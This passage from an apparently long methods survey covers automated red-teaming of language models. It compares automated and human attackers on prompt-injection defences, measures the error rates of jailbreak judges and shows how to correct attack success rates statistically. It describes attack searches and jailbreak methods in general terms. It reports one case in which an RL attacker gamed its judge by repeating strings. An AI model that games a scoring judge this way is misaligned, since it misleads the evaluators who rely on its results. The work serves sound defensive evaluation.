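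The agent repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script to reproduce every result. People intervened only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, but the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected to things that running the code could not test. In the personas paper, the agent had picked the traits by hand and used a measure that might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tried several signals for detecting a change in the data, found that none worked well, and argued that no good signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A robustness tester makes the same mistake by treating a few failed attacks as evidence that no attack can succeed.

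The agent's own AI reviewers had raised many of these objections, and none of the roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. But the reviews listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It rarely started over, although more than half of its budget for model use remained. The experts also judged which faults mattered most. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

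A second run on the tabular question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had many of the same problems. However, it used a data set with real changes, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. The original teams had also worked for months, so the resources were not equal. The released reviews and logs let other experts check the verdicts.

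### Coverage, speed and repetition

Automation's clearest advantage is that it can cover more cases. Nasr and colleagues ran their search on 32 combinations of model and defence, with about 80 test cases for most of them and roughly 2,500 test cases in all, while the comparison with people covered 29. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the combination.

Programs also keep going for longer than people. In one Crucible session, a script found a working attack after 613 small variations on the same idea had failed. Mulla and colleagues think a person would probably have given up after a few dozen attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) says that people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated white-box attacks find.

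An automated attacker can run again whenever the model changes, and its successful attacks can become training data. OpenAI says that training with GPT-Red helped GPT-5.6 Sol fail six times less often on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark than OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI argues that automated attackers will improve as the underlying models do. These are a developer's claims about its own products, but human contests can't easily match this use of testing, since each new version would need another contest.

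### Diagnosis, threat models and new ideas

Experts have the advantage when the test itself may be wrong. AI-Guardian's original evaluation ran without any error message, but Carlini recognised that some of its numbers were impossible. Automated scores can also mislead. During reinforcement learning against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues recognised that this was reward hacking and gave no meaningful evidence about the defence.

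People also choose the threat model, which can greatly change the result. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search reached a 76% attack success rate on one model without information about how MELON works. The same search reached 95% when the researchers gave it the defence's paper and code. A tester who assumed that a realistic attacker would not read the paper would have reported a safer system.

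The evidence that agents produce new ideas is more mixed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, and the agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined known methods. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, some human discoveries, such as attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines. By contrast, OpenAI says its attacker for Atlas finds novel attacks from start to finish. Human experts don't always need new ideas. Carlini says breaking AI-Guardian required none, and Tramèr and colleagues found the tools for their attacks in the existing literature.

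A robustness test can use both human experts and automated systems, because a successful attack counts whoever found it. Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks from their experts and both automated systems and replayed them with and without the defence. The defence reduced the pooled attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini from 83.3% to 31.0%. Seven fixed attack templates had succeeded only 7.7% of the time against the defence, though on a wider set of tasks. The pooled rate doesn't show which attacker was better, but it gives developers a more realistic estimate of the remaining risk.

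## How to validate an automated robustness result

Pooling attacks from people and programs gives a realistic estimate of risk only if we can tell which attacks worked. For attacks on language models, that depends on how accurately the judge labels the results, so validation has to start with the judge.

### How often judges are wrong

To test a judge, researchers have people label a sample of responses and then compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge scores as successes. The false-negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it scores as failures. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it scores correctly, or 100% minus the false-negative rate.

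*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests the judge used in a public ranking of commercial models by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The judge counts a response as a success only if three automated evaluators all pass it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six published judges on the same responses, using the same language model for every judge that needed a general-purpose one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares GPT-4 as a judge with one that looks for keywords. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry consortium's standard test, judged by an ensemble of language models.

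| Judge | Study | Labelled responses | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three evaluators that must all agree | Timm and colleagues | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions | Mu | 330 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4 | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict | Mu | 330 | 11.7% | 24.7% |
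| MLCommons ensemble | Maple and colleagues | 859 | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Keyword matching | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 | 53.2% | 13.2% |

Some of the rates for Mu's two judges were calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores, given that 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded. The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because each study chose its own responses and used its own definition of success. For instance, Mu's 330 responses include no outright refusals, which are the easiest to judge.

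High overall accuracy can hide a poor judge. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of 330 responses, but a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have agreed on 77.9%. The actual judge labeled 85 responses as successful attacks and was wrong about 30 of them. It also missed 18 real successes, which offset most of the false ones, so the measured success rate (25.8%) was close to the true one (22.1%). With fewer real successes to miss, the false ones would have inflated the measured rate more.

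Human labels contain errors too, but rechecking only the labels that differ from an automated judge's verdicts can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Timm and colleagues' automated evaluators disagreed with the human labels on 84 of 600 responses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict and changed 18 labels, which lowered the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody relabelled the 516 responses where the evaluators and human labels agreed, so relabelling could only reduce the measured error. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would have avoided this bias.

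*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but its percentages are reversed (78% harmful, 22% harmless). If the counts are right, as the rest of the description suggests, fewer than a quarter of the flags were correct. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

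The sample included only responses that one judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals, so this result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time overall. A second judge that always agreed with the first would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however well it handled refusals. But an attack success rate counts flagged responses, and a second judge was little help in telling which ones were flagged correctly. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem either. On several kinds of request, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

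### From verdicts to the true success rate

Suppose that an attack truly succeeds on a share $a$ of cases. The judge catches a share $s$ of these successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures. The success rate that it reports is then, on average,

$$p=a\,s+(1-a)\,f$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison unfair. In their example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and mislabels 16% of failed ones as successful. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%.

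Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$a=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. With Timm and colleagues' error rates, the formula corrects a reported success rate of 30% to $(0.30-0.023)/(0.764-0.023)\approx37\%$.

The correction can change low rates by a large proportion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula for a judge that decides whether two peer-review comments make the same criticism. The judge has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the formula corrects a reported 5% to about 2% but leaves a reported 20% at 20%.

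The correction works only if the judge errs as often on the test data as it did on the labelled sample. Maple and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the responses that people had labelled safe. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of about 38%, but the reported rate in the full benchmark was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Applying the correction to 18.65% gives a true rate of −42%, which is impossible, so the judge's false-positive rate in the full run must have been well below 37.9%. The labelled set may have contained more borderline responses, since it came from 15 requests and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. Without knowing the false-positive rate in the full run, nobody can calculate the true attack success rate.

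Missed successes can also change which jailbreaks pass a test. In FAR.AI's ranking, a jailbreak counts as universal if the judge marks it successful on at least 75% of the requests in one field. If the judge's sensitivity is 76.4%, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach that threshold on average. In biology, the evaluators missed a third of the real successes (20 of 60), so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average.

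Timm and colleagues' random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models in the July 2026 ranking, which may be partly because the judge missed some. The judge can't miss every universal jailbreak, because expert-guided attacks produced ten on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Strong jailbreaks may draw fuller answers, which are easier to recognise. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks but argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models.

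A corrected rate also needs a wider margin of error because the formula divides by $s-f$. A one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 1.3 points in the corrected rate with Timm and colleagues' judge, and 3 points with the keyword judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s-f$ is small. The labelled sample adds uncertainty too, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test data and the labelled data.

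Even a reported rate of 0% needs human labels, because a judge that never flags anything would also report 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, points out that a 0% result puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some cases independently.

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by using the judge less. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries, first counts the violations that a program can verify and sends only the remaining cases to a judge. It reports the verified share as a lower bound and separately gives the rate corrected for the judge's errors, to show how much those errors matter. Many prompt-injection tests could use the same approach, since a program can check whether an agent sent an e-mail or changed a file.

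### Small errors and many tries

An automated attacker may try one case dozens of times and count it as broken after the first success. Each try gives the judge another opportunity to make a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that a resistant case gets at least one false flag in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 2% and the attack gets 50 independent tries at a case, the chance that the judge wrongly marks at least one failed try as a success is $1-0.98^{50}\approx64\%$. Suppose an attack really breaks 10 cases out of 100. The judge would wrongly count about 57 of the other 90 as broken, and the tester would report a success rate of about 67%.

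A judge will often repeat the same verdict on similar responses, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The inflation can still reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate was Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of responses flagged as successful that people confirmed, Best-of-N came last. This correction removes false successes but can't add back missed ones, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

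A better judge is unlikely to be enough. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% to keep false breaks below 5% of resistant cases over 50 independent tries. Demonstrating this would take about 3,000 labelled failures with no false flags, and Timm and colleagues had 354. Having a person check the claimed breaks takes much less work, since there is only one per case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

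### Controls with known answers

A tester can check whether the attack was any good by running the whole pipeline on cases where the right answer is already known, since even a perfect judge can't show this.

Testing an agent on defences that experts have already broken shows how often it misses a real weakness. The agent should attack the same version that the experts did. Carlini and colleagues warn that AutoAdvExBench may contain simplified versions of some defences or use poor settings for them, so breaking the benchmark's version doesn't prove that the published defence fails.

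Recent defences are safer controls than older ones, because the model's training data may include an expert's attack on an older defence. However, Carlini and colleagues found that giving early agents the attack paper did not significantly raise their success rate.

Models with certified robustness show whether an agent claims breaks that don't exist. For the same images and limit, the true robust accuracy lies between the certificate's proven lower bound $L$ and the upper bound $U$ from a valid attack:

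$$L\le R(f)\le U$$

If a model's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 60% and the agent reports 45%, something is wrong with the test. The altered images may exceed the allowed limit, or the agent may have changed the model. This check catches only reports below the proven lower bound $L$. If the true robust accuracy is 70%, a false report of 65% would still pass.

A tester can also check an attack by planting a weakness for it to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to slightly modify a defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that fails on the modified network is too weak to support a claim that the unmodified one is robust. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had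 broken the defences passed it.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) applies the idea to programs meant to prove robustness. Its benchmark includes networks trained to contain adversarial examples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that certifies one of these networks as robust must have a fault, and the benchmark exposed faults in leading verifiers.

For language models, attacking the system without its defence can serve as a positive control. Nasr and colleagues' standard attack on GPT-5 Mini would have failed this control, because it did not work even without a defence.

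The plain request, with no attack, is a useful negative control if it gets as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times, with the randomness of its output set high. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, but the comparison suggests that repetition alone could account for much of the jailbreaks' success.

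Some of those requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in a category on political activities and found only one where an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Improving the judge or the attack cannot fix a test that uses harmless requests.

The judge needs controls too, such as refusals, meaningless text and harmful answers rewritten in another style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests safety judges with style changes and deliberately altered outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues report that one judge from the jailbreak literature flagged responses containing only placeholder or end-of-text markers. Controls must also be separate from the cases a developer used for tuning, so AUTO-ART's detection rate on its own twelve calibration cases proved little.

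### Signs that an attack went wrong

An agent can pass every control and still make a mistake on the next defence, so each run needs its own checks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six faults that a program can detect automatically:

- the gradient is missing or zero, so the attack has no direction to follow;
- the model's predictions are too unstable for the gradient to be reliable;
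- the attack found a successful image along the way but returned an unsuccessful one;
- the attack was still making progress when it stopped;
- the attack fools a substitute model but not the real one;
- the attack fails even with no limit on the change.

Most of these faults suggest a repair. Keeping the best image found so far fixes the third, and running more steps may fix the fourth. An agent could make both changes without understanding the defence. But a missing or unstable gradient usually requires a better substitute, which early agents were bad at finding.

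The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also includes evidence that a reader can inspect, such as a curve of accuracy against the size of the allowed change, a gradient-free attack, and per-image scoring across all attacks. The curve should fall to zero when the attacker can replace the whole image. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack was strong, as Popovic and colleagues showed for an earlier list of warning signs. If a check fails and nobody can repair the attack, the correct result to report is "not properly tested".

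### How much a failed attack is worth

Known-answer controls, such as defences that experts have already broken, help estimate how strongly a failed attack suggests that a defence is robust. Suppose an agent fails to break a new defence, but breaks 15 of 20 defences that experts have broken. Its estimated success rate on breakable defences is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

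A defence that survives the agent may still be breakable. How likely that is depends on what share of new defences are breakable, which nobody knows. This example assumes 80%. It also assumes that the agent makes no false claims, which is realistic for image classifiers because a program can check every break. Out of 100 new defences, 80 are then breakable, and the agent breaks 60 of them. Of the 40 it leaves unbroken, 20 are breakable, so a defence that survives has a 50% chance of being breakable.

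If $b$ is the share of new defences that are breakable and $q$ is the agent's success rate on them, then

$$P(\text{breakable}\mid\text{not broken})=\frac{b(1-q)}{b(1-q)+(1-b)}$$

The table gives this probability for several values of $q$, including both ends of the confidence interval, and for three assumptions about $b$:

| Agent's success rate on breakable defences | If 50% of new defences are breakable | If 80% are | If 95% are |
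|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 39% | 72% | 92% |
| 51% | 33% | 66% | 90% |
| 75% | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 91% | 8% | 26% | 63% |

The first row assumes that every defence in the benchmark is breakable, so it treats the AutoAdvExBench ensemble's 37% as the success rate on breakable defences. The earlier estimate applied the 37% to all new defences, which is why it was slightly lower, at 68% rather than 72%.

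Better results on the controls reduce this chance only slowly. An agent that broke all 20 could still have a true success rate of 83%, which would leave a 40% chance under the same assumption. Reducing the chance to 5% requires a success rate of about 99%. To show this, an agent would have to break more than 200 controls without a failure, and AutoAdvExBench contains far fewer defences than that. The controls may also be easier than new defences, because experts have already broken all of them.

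Running the agent again helps if its failures are random. If runs fail independently, a second run would raise the success rate from 75% to 94% and reduce the chance from 50% to 20%. But an agent that failed because it couldn't load the code will probably fail again.

### Comparing two agents

A comparison should give both agents the same defences and look at where their results differ. Defences that both break, or that neither breaks, don't help to decide which agent is better. Suppose that agent A breaks 24 of 40 defences and agent B breaks 18. The same totals can arise in different ways:

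| | Both break | Only A breaks | Only B breaks | Neither breaks | Exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 16 | $p\approx0.03$ |
| Example 2 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 | $p\approx0.29$ |

The test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 0 or 14 to 8. Only the first example gives much reason to think that A is better, although A leads by six defences in both. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only 24 and 18.

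Testers should also give each agent the same number of tries, amount of computing and tuning effort. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method drew 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to select one for the judge, while the second got a single response. A graph of success rate against the number of tries would show whether the ranking of the methods changes.

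Using one judge for both agents helps if its error rates are the same for both. Subtracting one reported rate from the other then cancels the false positives that both share:

$$p_A-p_B=(s-f)(a_A-a_B)$$

If the judge has the same error rates on both agents' attacks, the measured gap between the agents has the right sign but is smaller than the true gap. With Timm and colleagues' error rates, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 15. If the judge errs more often on one agent's attacks, even the sign can be wrong.

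Evaluators should also test both agents on held-out targets and at least one different task, because new targets of the same kind don't expose every form of reward hacking.

Single runs can also mislead. An agent that breaks a defence in 30% of its runs will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The average over runs is the right measure of the agent's performance, but the strongest attack from any run gives the best estimate of the defence's robustness. Runs on the same defence aren't independent samples, so the statistics should group them by defence. *ScopeBench* does this kind of grouping by resampling whole tasks when it calculates confidence intervals.

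For attacks rebuilt from papers, a tester can also compare the measured success rate with the published one. The tester should average the absolute gaps between the two, not the signed gaps that Fang and colleagues averaged for their headline figure.

### Expert review that includes the failures

People usually check an agent's successes, which is enough to confirm a break but not to estimate a success rate. Suppose that a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses. Experts review 200 of the flagged responses and confirm 150, then review 200 unflagged ones and find 4 real successes. The estimated number of successes is

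$$500\times\frac{150}{200}+9{,}500\times\frac{4}{200}=375+190=565$$

The success rate is therefore about 5.7%. Reviewing only the flagged responses would have given 3.75%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where finding 4 successes in a sample of 200 is consistent with anything from about 50 to 480 missed successes. A tester who can label more responses should take most of them from this group, although reading hundreds of refusals to find a few successes is tedious.

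The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which agent produced the attack. At least two people should label the same part of the sample, so that readers can see how often they agree. Maple and colleagues had nine people label 40 responses. Their agreement score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it provided practical help. One person then labelled the remaining responses, so any bias that person had would affect most of the labels.

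For attacks on image classifiers, experts should read the logs from a sample of failed runs, though they don't need to confirm the breaks. They should check whether the agent ever ran the model, found a useful gradient and let the attack finish. Runs that never got the model working shouldn't count as evidence of robustness, because they may have failed only because the defence's code was messy.

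### Checking the literature review

Measuring recall requires a list of relevant papers that experts compiled without seeing the agent's results. If the agent finds 45 of the 50 papers on the list, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%.

The experts will have missed papers too, and the overlap between the two lists helps estimate how many. If the agent found 90 relevant papers, and 45 of them are on the experts' list of 50, a simple estimate of the total is $50\times90/45=100$ papers. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the two searches are independent. But both searches find famous papers easily, so the real total is probably higher.

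A tester should measure recall separately for papers that attack defences, because missing one can reverse a conclusion. The tester can ask about a defence known to be broken, such as k-winners-take-all, and check whether the agent reports the successful attack or only the original claim. A few dozen defences with published breaks would make a reasonable test set.

To check the claims, a reviewer compares a random sample of them with the passages they cite, including the dataset, the perturbation limit and what the attacker knew. If a sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. To measure the reviewer's accuracy, someone else can plant errors in the sample, such as changing a limit of 8/255 to 16/255. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors and finds 8 real ones, the sample probably contains about 10 real errors, assuming the planted errors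 are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Matching checks to claims

| Claim | Check that it needs | What a failed check means |
|---|---|---|
| This attack broke the defence | Rerun it on an untouched copy; for text, have a person read the response | The break doesn't count |
| The attack works on a given share of cases | Human labels for flagged and unflagged responses from the same run | The figure may reflect the judge's errors |
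| The agent's claimed breaks are real | Certified models for images; plain requests with equal tries for text | The test contains a fault, or repetition explains the successes |
| The defence resisted a serious attack | Failure indicators, a planted weakness and defences that experts have broken | Nobody has properly tested the defence |
| One agent is better than another | The same defences, equal budgets, several runs and a paired test | The lead may come from extra tries or luck |
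| The method works on new targets | Held-out targets and a different task | The agent may have adapted to the benchmark |
| The review covers the literature | Recall against an independent expert list, with attack papers counted separately | A missing paper may overturn the conclusion |
| The review reports its sources correctly | A blind comparison of randomly chosen claims with their source passages | The extracted figures need correction before anyone chooses tests from them |
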